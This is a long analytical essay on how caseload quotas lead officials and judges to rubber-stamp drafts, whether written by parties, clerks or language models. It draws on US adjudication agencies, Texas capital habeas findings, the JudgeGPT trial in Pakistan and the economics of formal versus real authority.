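Managers sometimes respond to a productive year by asking for more. In May 2024, after a record year for output, managers at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals proposed stricter standards for its attorneys, according to *Performance Standards Changes*, an account by the union AFGE Local 17.

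### Immigration judges

US immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, decide whether the government can deport someone. In 2018 the department announced that a judge would have to complete at least 700 cases a year for a satisfactory rating. Judges who completed between 560 and 700 would be rated as needing improvement, and those who completed fewer as unsatisfactory, according to Newser. USAFacts' *Are immigration judges keeping up with rising caseloads?* reports that the average judge completed 566 cases in 2015, just above the cutoff for an unsatisfactory rating. The judges' union called the target unprecedented and a risk to judicial independence, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported.

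The standard also included a quality check, but it could only catch errors in cases that were appealed. Judges had to keep their remand rate, or how often the appeals board sent their cases back, below 15%, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

The department revoked judges' individual quotas in October 2021. In September 2025, its acting director for the immigration courts wrote in *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (Owen, 2025) that the quotas would not return "at the present time". Owen instead set targets for each court as a whole, which should complete 95% of new deportation cases within a year, or within 60 days if the person is in detention.

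Owen's targets apply only to new and reopened cases, but the same judges also have to find time for the old ones. The American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) calls the one-year target mathematically impossible because the average pending case is already 636 days old. That overstates the point, since the target doesn't cover those old cases.

Owen also argues that critics of the 700-case quota were wrong, because judges averaged about 958 cases in the 2024 fiscal year without one. That is an hour and 50 minutes per case. The average suggests that 700 was achievable, but completed cases range from disputed asylum claims to short orders ending the proceedings. It therefore doesn't measure how long judges spend on difficult cases or whether they decide them correctly. It also shows that a heavy caseload can raise output well past the old quota even without a quota in force.

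The Congressional Research Service (2026) counted 557 permanent immigration judges at the end of 2025, down 178 from the 2024 peak. With fewer judges, matching the 2024 total of about 704,500 cases would require each to complete 1,265 a year, at 83 minutes per case. The Justice Department reports that completions per judge rose by 31% in the 2025 fiscal year. The Center for Immigration Studies' *Trump II Boosts Immigration Judge Hiring to Alleviate the ‘Chokepoint’* reports that new hires in May 2026 brought the number of judges to nearly 700. This somewhat reduces the number of cases each would need to complete.

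### Disability judges and the cheaper outcome

The Social Security Administration has about 1,350 judges who hear appeals from people it has refused disability benefits. Since 2007 it has expected each judge to issue 500 to 700 decisions and dismissals a year, which allows between two and a half and three and a half hours per case. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021), an audit for Congress, found that the agency had kept no record of how it chose those numbers and had never formally reviewed them. The agency said it had used trend data and the views of some regional managers. In 2007, 43% of judges decided 500 or more cases, according to Federal Times (2021).

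Meanwhile, the average case file grew to five times its earlier size. A judge who spent three and a half hours only reading would have 63 seconds a page for a 200-page file, but less than 13 seconds a page for a 1,000-page file. Of the 54 judges who answered GAO's survey, 47 thought the target was too high, though the respondents came from only six offices and had an obvious interest in a lower target. The judges' union had commissioned its own study of the target in 2015, but the agency repeatedly declined to evaluate whether the target was still reasonable, according to Federal Times.

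The agency had good reason to want faster decisions. In 2020, claimants waited about a year for a hearing decision, and GAO had earlier found that 1.2% of people who appealed died before they got a final decision.

The judges' union sued over the target, arguing that a quota would push judges towards awarding benefits. Awards take less time than refusals, it said, because nobody will appeal an award and so the judge can write it with less care. Judge Posner (2015), in *Association of Administrative, et al v. Carolyn Colvin*, noted evidence that the judges who decide the most cases also award benefits more often, although that could be because judges who favour awards finish sooner.

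Posner still ruled against the union, because the agency wanted faster decisions rather than more awards, and the law gave judges no remedy for a side effect of a genuine production quota. He compared the judges to a poultry worker who has less time to debone each chicken when the line speeds up. The work gets worse, but nobody would call that an attack on the worker's independence. He did think that a 15-minute limit on hearings might be unconstitutional. Judge Ripple agreed with the result but was less comfortable with the reasoning, and warned that well-meaning officials can also seriously harm judging.

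The union's argument matters for model-written drafts because a quota favours whichever outcome takes less time. For Social Security judges, that was an award. For Haddow, it is whatever the draft proposes, since she can sign it at once but needs 45 minutes to rewrite it for the opposite outcome. If she has 30 minutes per appeal after the hearing, one correction takes the time of one and a half appeals. The quota would then reinforce any mistake the model tends to make, in either direction. By Posner's reasoning, a referee could not challenge the quota as long as the agency only wanted speed.

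### Clearing asylum and visa queues

Some targets apply to a whole queue. In December 2022 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised to clear about 92,000 older asylum claims by the end of 2023. The Home Office hired more caseworkers and shortened its guidance. It also sent questionnaires to claimants from a few countries, such as Syria and Afghanistan, so it could grant many of their claims without an interview. In January 2024 it announced that it had cleared the backlog, although about 4,500 of the claims still had no decision.

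Skipping those interviews was a reasonable way to save time, because the Home Office granted nearly all claims from those countries. But where managers have long put output ahead of quality, they could easily respond to the 23 minutes a caseworker saves with an interview summary by raising the target.

Canada's immigration department has used a spreadsheet-based tool called Chinook since 2018 to process applications to visit, study or work. It displays details from many applications in rows, so an officer can review them without opening each file and can record decisions on several at once. A note generator offers standard reasons for refusal. The department says that Chinook contains no AI and that an officer makes every decision.

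In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant for a work permit argued that software had decided his case. The Federal Court rejected this because the evidence was that a visa officer had made the decision. The judge accepted that software had assembled some of the material, but said the court's job was to ask whether the decision was reasonable, even if the officer had used AI, because doing otherwise would "elevate process over substance". This is nearly the reverse of the 1936 *Morgan* rule, under which a correct decision can still be invalid.

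A court that looks only at the decision and the record can still catch a stock refusal that ignores the applicant's evidence. It would have more trouble telling whether an officer read the file before signing a language model's draft, because the draft can mention the applicant's job, savings and family.

### One employee and 85,300 signatures

The clearest case of a target encouraging staff to rubber-stamp decisions did not involve a language model. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays disability benefits to veterans. One employee decides a claim, another prepares the payment and the letter, and a senior employee checks and authorises the result. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025), one senior employee in Philadelphia authorised about 85,300 claims in three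 years, 19 times the national average. This employee spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each claim, compared with about 21 minutes for other senior employees.

The investigators could see which documents the employee had opened. In the first half of 2024 the employee authorised about 15,600 decisions and opened about 17,700 documents, but 91% of those documents were the written decisions. Only 28 were claim applications, which an authoriser needs to check that the decision covers everything the veteran asked for. In a random sample of 32 decisions, 27 had at least one error, though some errors were procedural and did not affect anyone's payments. The investigators didn't examine other employees' work in the same way, so we can't tell how many errors a slower authoriser would have missed.

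Completed claims count towards the performance ratings of the office's managers, and sometimes towards directors' bonuses. This one employee supplied between 36% and 56% of the office's annual goal. Unless somebody else had done those claims, the office would have missed its goal in all three years. An assistant manager wrote to colleagues that "I need 4 people to do the work of" this employee. When the district office objected, Philadelphia's managers set a limit of eight to ten authorisations an hour, which still allowed only six to eight minutes for each.

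The employee passed the VA's quality check every year. Reviewers looked at three randomly chosen cases a month, less than 1% of the employee's work, but the small sample can't fully explain the passes. If 84% of decisions contained an error, as the investigators estimated, all three cases would be error-free in only about one month in 250. The reviewers must have used a looser standard than the investigators, or missed the errors too.

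### The VA's dispute over staff and software

The VA now has software that could make this kind of signing easier. Its Automated Decision Support system searches a veteran's file and summarizes the evidence for the employee who decides the claim, but doesn't propose an outcome. The VA had planned another tool that would propose a disability rating for an employee to approve, but it told The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, that it had paused the plan indefinitely.

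The average wait for a decision on a VA disability claim has fallen from about five months at the start of 2025 to under three. At a hearing in July 2026, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that the VA had 2,700 fewer claims examiners than in January 2025. She also said that the VA's AI tools often produce incorrect information and that the agency punishes employees who miss their production targets, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. A VA official replied that a trained employee decides every disability claim.

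The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) states that the summary does not relieve employees of their duty to search the evidence. A lawyer quoted in Law Week Colorado's *AI at the VA* doubts that they have time to read a 10,000-page file and says, "They often look at what the system says and hit go." He has seen the resulting decisions but not the employees at work, so his claim is an informed guess.

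The VA says its automation tools have improved accuracy, according to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) cites employees who said the software makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. The VA's accuracy figures give both sides some support. In spring 2026 its employees decided about 94% of individual medical issues correctly, which is below the 98% target and the 97% of early 2022, but above the 90% that the VA reports for the end of the Biden administration. Only 84% of whole claims were free of errors.

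The overall figures can't settle this, because the VA also hired about 10,000 new claims processors between 2021 and 2024, many of whom will have improved with practice. Comparing similar claims decided with and without the summary would be much more useful. In March 2026, Rep. Cohen's office (2026) asked the VA for part of that comparison, the number of tool-assisted claims in which reviewers had found quality errors.

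The VA processes some claims from start to finish without an employee. In its pension service, a rule-based system produced at least 8,000 decisions or letters with faults such as missing findings in the claimant's favour or incomplete summaries of the evidence. The VA Office of Inspector General also found that quality reviews were less rigorous for automated claims than for others.

The VA has also raised targets at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, where it now expects top attorneys to draft four decisions a week instead of three. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 10 hours for each decision, down from about 13. Kate Kovarovic, a lawyer who left the board in January 2026 partly because of the higher quotas, told The War Horse that exhausted attorneys would read files faster and miss things. Katz (2026), in *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, reports that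 the number of pending requests for a second review of a claim, a step before the board, has doubled since January 2025. The increase could reflect more errors, but the VA has also decided a record number of claims, according to GovCIO.

### The trial with Pakistani judges

The strongest evidence that AI can speed up official decisions without making them worse comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe JudgeGPT, an assistant they built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected to a library of Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups.

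| Group | Judges | Average logins | Average prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | about 56 | about 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | about 10 | about 25 |
| The general course only | 182 | no access | no access |

The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute lectures with practical exercises, and covered how to check the assistant's citations. It changed how often judges used JudgeGPT and what they used it for. They requested more summaries and improvements to their own text, and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

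Because Pakistan publishes court statistics by district and not by judge, the researchers compared districts where more judges had joined the first group by March 2024 with districts where fewer had. In the median district, about a fifth of judges had joined, and the estimated effect was 1,848 more resolved cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, but this result was no longer statistically significant after the strictest corrections.

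The written opinions didn't seem to get worse either. In blind comparisons of opinions from before and after the training, a language model rated the later one better about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42% of the time for judges without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's choice in 71% of comparisons, about as often as they agreed with each other.

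Judges with the assistant did not report working longer hours. If they resolved more cases in the same time, they spent less time on each, so they seem to have used the time saved to resolve more cases rather than to review each one for longer.

The estimated gain in output may be too high. For a fifth of the judges to raise a district's output by 6.3%, each would have to resolve about 32% more cases. Judges reported deciding 115 cases a month on average, so each would have to resolve roughly 435 more a year, using about 200 prompts. Two additional cases per prompt is a lot, even if a judge can reuse the same wording in many similar cases. The estimate also relies on a single year of court statistics after the training. But it stayed positive when the researchers tested it in several ways, including leaving out one region at a time.

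In about 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In another fifth, they had already decided on the answer and wanted help writing it. In the remaining fifth, they delegated the substance, either by asking JudgeGPT what the right decision was or by having it produce the reasoning or a whole opinion with little input of their own.

The one-fifth figure is a share of prompts, not cases, so it makes delegated judging look more common than it was. For a judge who wrote 200 prompts over 40 weeks, it comes to about 40 prompts, while the average judge would decide more than 1,000 cases in that time. Even if each of those prompts settled a different case, they would account for about 4% of the judge's decisions. The trial is therefore good evidence about an assistant that judges consult when they want help, but much weaker evidence about a system like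 Nevada's, which gives the referee a finished draft to sign.

### What appeal rates can detect

Mehmood and colleagues treat appeals as a sign of quality. This is reasonable because they have little other evidence, and it will take years to learn how many decisions higher courts reverse. But a steady or falling appeal rate doesn't rule out rubber-stamping.

In an earlier example, Haddow was right in 80% of appeals when she worked alone, and the drafts were right in 90%. Suppose that 10% of people with a wrong decision appeal, and 2% of people with a right one. When Haddow works alone, there are 36 appeals per 1,000 decisions. If she signs every draft unread, there are 28, a fall of more than a fifth, even though she no longer judges the cases.

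Appeals are better for detecting a rise in wrong decisions, if people who get one are much more likely to appeal than people who don't. Suppose that in the median Pakistani district, the fifth of judges with JudgeGPT had doubled their share of wrong decisions from 4% to 8%. If 10% of people appeal after a wrong decision and 2% after a right one, the district would have had 0.64 more appeals per 1,000 decisions. The researchers found a slight fall, which would be evidence against such a large rise in errors. But if only 4% of people appeal after a wrong decision, the increase would be 0.16 per 1,000, which is about the size of the fall they found and much harder to tell from chance.

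Whether people appeal also depends on what they know. Pruett would probably appeal because he remembers asking for his day shifts back. Someone who doesn't know which facts matter may read a confidently worded letter and assume the agency is right.

The VA says its appeal rate has stayed at about 11% while it has sped up, which is mildly reassuring. But a steady appeal rate can coexist with many faulty decisions among the cases that judges examine. The federal court that hears veterans' cases returns about 80% of the board decisions it reviews, according to the law firm CCK Law. The error rate across all decisions is surely lower, because the court sees only cases that veterans and their lawyers thought worth pursuing.

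A change in the rules for appeals can also make decisions look better than they are. AILA says a regulation issued in February 2026 requires the immigration appeals board to dismiss cases without a full review unless a majority of its permanent members vote to hear them. If the board reviews fewer cases, it will send fewer back, and judges' remand rates will fall even if the judges decide cases as they did before.

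## Judges who sign orders drafted by one party

Appeals can also miss rubber-stamping because higher courts defer to findings of fact that a judge has signed, even if someone else wrote them. American judges signed text written by others long before language models existed, and researchers have counted how often judges in one Texas county changed it.

### Why judges ask the parties to write

Trial judges often have to state the facts they have found and the legal conclusions they draw from them. Many ask the lawyers for "proposed findings", a document written as if the judge already agreed with it, which the judge can adopt, edit or ignore. Some judges ask both sides for proposed findings, while others announce who has won and have the winner write the findings.

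Ulate (2019), in *The Ghost in the Courtroom*, says judges sign orders drafted by one party because they lack time and staff. In 2008, the median state court received more than 1,500 cases per judge, not counting traffic cases. The United States has about 30,000 state judges and 1,700 federal judges but only a little over 15,000 law clerks, who research and draft for judges, which leaves many judges without one.

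The practice has some merit, because the lawyers know the file well and two opposing drafts can show a judge what is in dispute. But in 1963 Judge J. Skelly Wright warned new federal judges against "simply signing what some lawyer puts under your nose". He said that lawyers will state their own side as strongly as they can, and that an appeals court then can't tell why the judge decided the case as he did.

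Doyle Lee Hamm, whom an Alabama court had sentenced to death, argued that his lawyer should have presented evidence of his brain damage. On 3 December 1999, the state submitted an 89-page draft opinion rejecting the claim. The judge signed it the following Monday with "Proposed" still in the title. A judge on the federal appeals court that later heard the case said he did not believe "for a second" that the trial judge had gone through the whole opinion. The court criticised the practice in a footnote but upheld the order. In *Wood v. Allen*, a brief for an association of defence lawyers, Marcus, Lipper and colleagues call verbatim adoption typical of such cases in Alabama.

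### 191 sets of findings in Harris County

Harris County, which includes Houston, has accounted for more executions since 1977 than any state except Texas itself. A Texas prisoner sentenced to death can file a habeas application, which raises claims based on evidence from outside the trial, such as proof that the defence lawyers missed an important witness. The application usually goes to the court that convicted him. Under a 1995 law, both sides submit proposed findings. The judge then makes findings and recommends an outcome to the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, which decides.

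Steiker, Marcus and Posel (2018), in *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, compared the prosecutors' proposed findings with those the county's judges had signed since 1995. They had complete records for 199 sets of findings, and the prosecutors had opposed the prisoner's claims in 191 of them.

| What the judge did | Sets of findings |
|---|---|
| Signed the prosecutors' document without even changing its heading | 167 |
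| Kept the prosecutors' findings but changed the title, order or layout | 16 |
| Recommended refusal in findings that were at least partly original | 2 |
| Recommended relief for the prisoner | 6 |

Judges adopted 183 of the 191 sets of prosecutors' findings verbatim (96%). Of the 40 judges with full records, 34 did so every time. The researchers could confirm a live hearing in only 25 instances.

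Most of these claims may have been weak, which would explain why the judges rejected them, but it is harder to explain why they left the wording alone. The sets contained about 111 findings and conclusions on average. A careful judge who changed one in a hundred would leave about a third of the sets untouched. To leave 96% untouched, she would have to change only about one in 2,700. This assumes that objections are spread evenly, which they weren't, and a judge may let a sentence stand because it is good enough, as the eye surgeon did with the advice about washing hair. Even so, it is hard to believe that the judges weighed each finding.

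The dates also suggest that some judges signed without checking the findings. In one case, prosecutors filed 105 findings and the judge signed them the next day. In another, the judge signed 169 on the day they arrived. Checking those at a minute each would take almost three hours, which is possible in a day, especially for a judge who remembers the hearing. But fast reading can't explain some of the other cases. One judge signed 13 days before the deadline for submissions, before the defence had sent its version. Another signed findings in a colleague's case by mistake, and two weeks later the colleague signed an identical copy. On one set, a judge wrote, "I think I've previously signed this."

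Sticky notes in the court files suggest that prosecutors sometimes gave judges copies of the draft privately, so a judge may have had longer to review it than the filing dates show. That would make the review less hasty than it looks, but it would also mean that the judge was discussing the draft with only one side.

Some of the findings conflicted with the evidence. Anthony Medina argued that his trial lawyers should have obtained records of his good behaviour in jail. His lead lawyer replied in a sworn statement that leaving them out was a deliberate strategy, because such evidence rarely impresses juries. But the trial transcript shows that the defence did tell the jury Medina had caused no trouble in jail, until the prosecution objected that there was no evidence for it. The judge signed all 254 of the prosecutor's findings, which repeatedly relied on the lawyer's "credible" statement.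 Both the statement and the findings misspelled the name of the second defence lawyer, which suggests that the prosecutor had drafted both. (Marcus, one of the study's authors, was representing Medina in federal court when it came out.)

In Martin Draughon's case, the dispute was whether he had fired at the crowd or over it while fleeing a robbery. His habeas lawyers produced an expert who said the fatal bullet showed signs of a ricochet. The judge held no hearing and signed findings that dismissed this evidence. A federal court later held a hearing, heard evidence that contradicted the findings, and ruled for Draughon.

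The judge's findings against Steven Butler relied on a psychologist who later agreed, in a settlement with the state, to stop assessing death-row prisoners for intellectual disability. The Court of Criminal Appeals told the judge to reconsider. The judge asked only the prosecution for new findings and signed what it sent. In at least 19 places, the prosecutors had deleted the word "credible" from references to the psychologist's statement, while still relying on it.

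These three cases are illustrations, and nobody has checked all 191 sets against the evidence, so the study gives no error rate. The 96% figure also doesn't measure how often judges would sign a neutral draft. At least 37 of the 47 judges who signed findings had worked for the county's prosecutors, and all the regular judges had to win partisan elections. Many were also reviewing trials they had run themselves. The law entitled them to a draft from each side, but the researchers confirmed only three contested cases in which a judge adopted the prisoner's. These judges seem to have trusted one drafter rather than signing whatever text came first.

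### How an unread draft gains force

The Court of Criminal Appeals gives "almost total deference" to a trial judge's findings of fact if the record supports them. A 2002 study found that the appeals court adopted the trial court's findings and conclusions in 92% of the cases examined. If the prisoner then goes to federal court, a 1996 statute requires that court to defer to the state courts. So once a judge signs findings that a prosecutor wrote to win the case, two higher courts may be reluctant to reopen them.

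Appeals courts have good reasons to defer to trial judges' findings of fact. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, NC* (1985) that trial judges see the witnesses and have more practice at finding facts. Repeating their work on appeal would use a lot of court resources and probably add little accuracy. A federal appeals court can therefore overturn a trial judge's finding only if the finding is "clearly erroneous", meaning that the appeals court is firmly convinced of a mistake. It can't overturn a finding just because it would have weighed the evidence differently, even if all the evidence is on paper.

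These reasons assume that the trial judge did the work. Phyllis Anderson, a teacher, applied to run a city's recreation programme, but a committee of four men and one woman chose a man. After a two-day trial, the judge issued a short memorandum finding sex discrimination and asked Anderson's lawyer to write fuller findings. An appeals court examined the findings more strictly because her lawyer had drafted them, and reversed the decision.

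The Supreme Court restored the judge's ruling in Anderson's case. The justices criticised verbatim adoption and warned of "overreaching and exaggeration" by lawyers who know they have already won. But they said even findings adopted verbatim belong to the court and are subject to the ordinary standard of review. This was easy to accept in Anderson's case because the judge had reached the main conclusions first, let the city object at length, and issued findings that differed considerably from the lawyer's draft. A judge who signs 169 findings on the day they arrive may not have taken any of these steps.

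*Anderson* is in tension with the 1936 *Morgan* rule, under which an official's decision can be invalid if he never considered the evidence. In both lines of cases, the Supreme Court disapproved of officials who adopt other people's work unexamined. But under *Anderson*, appeals courts treat what a judge signs as his own judgment unless the findings look clearly wrong, and this deference makes the courts less likely to notice clear errors.

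The Court returned to the subject in *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010). Lawrence Jefferson, who had been sentenced to death in Georgia, said that his lawyers had failed to investigate a childhood head injury. A state judge found that a psychologist had told the lawyers that investigating it was unnecessary. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2010), prosecutors had prepared that finding without the defence present, the judge had adopted it verbatim, and the psychologist denied giving the advice. A federal appeals court still deferred to the finding.

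The Supreme Court sent Jefferson's case back. The statute that governed it required federal courts to presume that a state court's finding was correct unless one of eight exceptions applied, and the appeals court had considered only one of them, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Jefferson v. Upton, USSC No. 09-8852, 5/24/10* (2010). Jefferson had filed his claim before the stricter 1996 statute, so the ruling is of limited help to later prisoners. The ruling also didn't establish that findings lose their force whenever a judge adopts them verbatim. Ray Freeney, whose judge had signed 13 days early, lost in a federal appeals court that deferred to the findings, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2019, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Rubberstamping*.

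Deference could hurt Colin Pruett in the same way. If a court asks only whether some evidence supports the finding that he never raised the schedule change, the garbled line in the transcript might be enough to uphold that finding.

### A party, a clerk and a model

A prosecutor's draft differs from a model's in ways that affect how much a judge should trust it. Drafts by judges' law clerks are a useful third comparison.

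| | Party to the case | Law clerk | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in the outcome | Wants to win | Usually none, apart from personal views | No stake, but its errors may favour one side |
| Access to the file | Full, but may leave out unhelpful evidence | Usually full | Only what someone uploads and the software can read |
| Accountability to the judge | Owes the court honesty but works for a client | The judge hires, questions and can dismiss the clerk | The judge can reject its text, but can't discipline it |

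The model has an advantage over a prosecutor because it has no stake in the case. But a judge knows which way a prosecutor's draft will lean, and the other side has good reason to point out its errors if the judge waits to hear them. Haddow doesn't know which way her draft will lean, and Pruett doesn't see it until she has signed. Any slant in the model can also affect thousands of cases, while a clerk's habits affect only one judge's work.

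Judges' use of clerks shows that drafting by others can be an accepted part of judging. Ulate cites a 2011 study by Rosenthal and Yoon that found strong evidence that US Supreme Court justices increasingly rely on clerks to write their opinions. But the study is about who writes the opinions, and a justice may still have decided the case before the clerk started. A judge can also ask a clerk which exhibits he read and what he was unsure about. A model can answer the same questions, but Haddow would have to check whether its answers were true.

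The three kinds of drafter are also starting to overlap. In 2025, two federal judges issued documents containing false quotations and citations to cases that don't exist. The judges traced the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI, according to *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026). The text came from people who worked for the judges, which may have made it look safer than it was. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors. Ferrari and colleagues also mention a Georgia case in which a trial court's order relied on non-existent case law.

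### Drafting tools in three court systems

A Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year on average, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day, according to Ferrari and colleagues. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 56 minutes per ruling, less any time spent on hearings or interim orders. Brazilian courts have built their own drafting tools. In Rio de Janeiro's state courts, judges can ask a tool called ASSIS to draft a decision from the case file and earlier judgments. One of the national high courts has a similar tool, Logos. The Supreme Court's MARIA drafts summaries of opinions for the justices to edit.

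National rules from March 2025, which Ferrari helped to write, require a person to review AI-generated text before it goes into a decision. They also forbid judges from asking a model what the outcome should be. But a draft ruling normally includes an outcome, so a judge can be sure of obeying that ban only by choosing the outcome before requesting the draft.

American courts have moved more slowly and less uniformly. Wu describes a survey of 112 federal judges. More than 60% had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work, and about 22% used one daily or weekly. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, sometimes has a model draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, but only after he has decided the case. In March 2026 the Los Angeles court announced a year-long pilot of a tool called Learned Hand, limited to certain civil motions. New York's court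 policy bars judges from using AI to make the decision itself.

Some Chinese courts use software that finds similar past cases and drafts judgments from them. Ferrari and colleagues report that judges who disagree with an AI ruling must in some settings explain why in writing, much as Home Office staff must when they reject a recommendation. They also report that FaXin, a national legal model introduced in 2024, alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation. The system logs each action and links it to the judge's performance review.

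The alerts give a judge who has read the file and found the model wrong a personal reason to sign its draft anyway. They could also catch careless or corrupt decisions, and China's courts have made consistency between judges an explicit aim. Ferrari and colleagues rely on published sources for China, including a forthcoming paper for the details of the alerts, and say it is unclear how many decisions involve AI. They also note that decisions shaped by the model become training data for later versions. If judges sign the model's mistakes to avoid an alert, later versions will be trained on those mistakes as if they were precedent.

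## Who decides when officials ratify most drafts

A Texas judge who signs a prosecutor's findings without reading them has the legal authority to decide the case, but the prosecutor has in effect decided it. It is harder to say who has in effect decided a case when a model wrote the draft, because the people who shaped the draft may never have seen the case.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate recommends one. The boss finds out which project suits her best with probability *E*. If she does, she chooses it whatever the subordinate recommends. The subordinate finds out which project suits him best with probability *e*. If only he knows, she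 accepts his recommendation, because she might pick something worse on her own. His recommendation therefore prevails with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose the chance that Joan Haddow forms an independent view of an appeal is *E* = 0.2, and the chance that the drafting system has a usable answer is *e* = 0.95. The draft then prevails in (1 − 0.2) × 0.95, or 76%, of appeals, although Haddow has the right to decide all of them.

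| Chance that the official forms her own view | Her view prevails | The draft prevails | Neither has an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 76% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 85.5% | 4.5% |

In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens when neither the principal nor the agent has an answer. But an appeal has to be decided for one side or the other, so when no one has an answer, the outcome depends on the agency's default.

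An acceptance rate would not show this division. If Haddow forms her own view on 20% of drafts (*E* = 0.2) and agrees with nine in ten of those, she changes only about 2% of all drafts.

Overload lowers *E*. If Haddow decides 700 appeals a year and has time to form her own view in 140 of them, *E* is 0.2. If the target doubles to 1,400 and her reading time stays the same, *E* falls to 0.1 and the draft prevails in 85.5% of appeals. Aghion and Tirole derive the same effect for a boss who supervises more people, because each added person makes it harder for her to look into the others' work. They also show that she is more likely to rubber-stamp a proposal when the decision is urgent.

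Better drafts also lower *E*. In the model, the boss's gain from finding out for herself is (1 − *αe*)*B*, where *B* is the value to her of the best choice and *α* is the share of that value she gets, on average, from the subordinate's choice. If *α* is 0.9 and *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.95, her gain falls by about three-quarters, from 0.55*B* to 0.145*B*. She has much less reason to investigate, even if she is neither lazy nor biased.

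Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in this loss of control. Subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when their boss seldom overrules them, so a firm can do best with a somewhat overloaded boss. That advantage mostly disappears with a language model, which won't analyze Pruett's file more carefully when Haddow stops reading it.

The model also assumes that the boss knows whether her view is her own. Gwen Pask believed she had reached her own conclusion about Nadir Selim's asylum claim, but she had based it on the facts selected for a summary. A researcher who asked caseworkers how often they formed their own view would count her conclusion as independent and so overestimate *E*.

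### Design choices that act as policy

If officials follow the draft in three-quarters of appeals, the people who shape the drafts have much of the real authority. Several seemingly technical choices could affect an appeal like Pruett's.

| Design choice | What it could change |
|---|---|
| The prompt, or instructions to the model | Whether a spoken complaint counts as raising the problem, or only a written one |
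| The facts extracted | Whether the software reads a photograph of a text message |
| The default when evidence is thin | Whether the draft refuses benefit when the worker says he complained and the supervisor can't remember |
| The template | Whether the letter has to discuss what the employer could have done |
| The test of a correct draft | Whether testers mark a strict reading of "good cause" as right or wrong |

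An engineer might leave out photographs because they are expensive to process. That would hurt people who text their supervisor from a warehouse far more than office workers who complain by email. The choice of test matters just as much. Nevada's 90% standard relied on state workers' judgments of which rulings were correct, so a tool built to pass would have to follow those workers' reading of the law.

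Suppose an agency with 20 referees decides 10,000 appeals a year. Someone adds a line to the prompt telling the model to accept a worker's claim to have raised a problem only if there is a written record of it. As a result, 500 drafts (5%) change from allowing the appeal to refusing it. The referees would have signed the old versions, and they reverse 150 (30%) of the new ones. The other 350 people lose appeals they would have won, although no referee chose the stricter rule.

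Each referee sees about 25 of the flipped drafts in a year, or one every two weeks. She has no old drafts to compare them with, so she is unlikely to notice the change. If a single referee had adopted the stricter reading, it would have affected only her 500 cases.

The change might be accidental. A new version of the model could apply "raised the problem" more strictly than the old one, even with the same prompt. The agency would find out only if it ran both versions on the same closed files before switching.

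Aghion and Tirole suggest identifying who has real authority by looking at whom other people try to win over. A group that helps unemployed workers might once have offered training to referees, but in this agency it would do better to meet whoever edits the prompt.

### From caseworkers to system designers

Software took over officials' judgment in some Dutch agencies long before language models existed. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened with student grants. Officials used to judge each applicant individually, with a great deal of freedom. They sometimes had to estimate a shopkeeper's income because the accounts were poor, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

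The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. By the early 1980s the software proposed the decisions, and officials could do little more than accept or reject them. They were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they "merely pressed a button". A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials.

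Bovens and Zouridis call the early department a street-level bureaucracy, because its officials dealt directly with the public and used their own judgment. It became a screen-level bureaucracy when officials began working through a computer that guided their decisions. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases by itself, and an official looks at one only if somebody objects. Haddow's office is at the screen level, because she still signs every letter.

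The discretion that caseworkers lose passes to system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who have to define vague terms and decide how the software will apply the law. Their choices can be wrong. For example, the designers of the student finance system built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court rejected.

This account only partly fits language models. The Dutch designers turned the law into decision trees, so an expert could trace how the software used a parent's income. The designers of Haddow's tool might only tell the model to decide whether the employer had "a reasonable chance" to fix the problem. Whether nine days is enough then depends partly on how a company trained the model, probably without considering unemployment appeals. Authority still moves away from the caseworker, but the agency's designers share it with the company, and some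 of the drafts' tendencies were not chosen by anyone.

That weakens one of the remedies Bovens and Zouridis propose, which is to let the public see an agency's decision trees and checklists. If the Home Office published the prompt it has withheld, people could learn what it asked the model to do, but they still couldn't tell how strict or complete the summaries are. The department would also have to publish results from a set of sample cases, and publish new ones whenever it changed the model.

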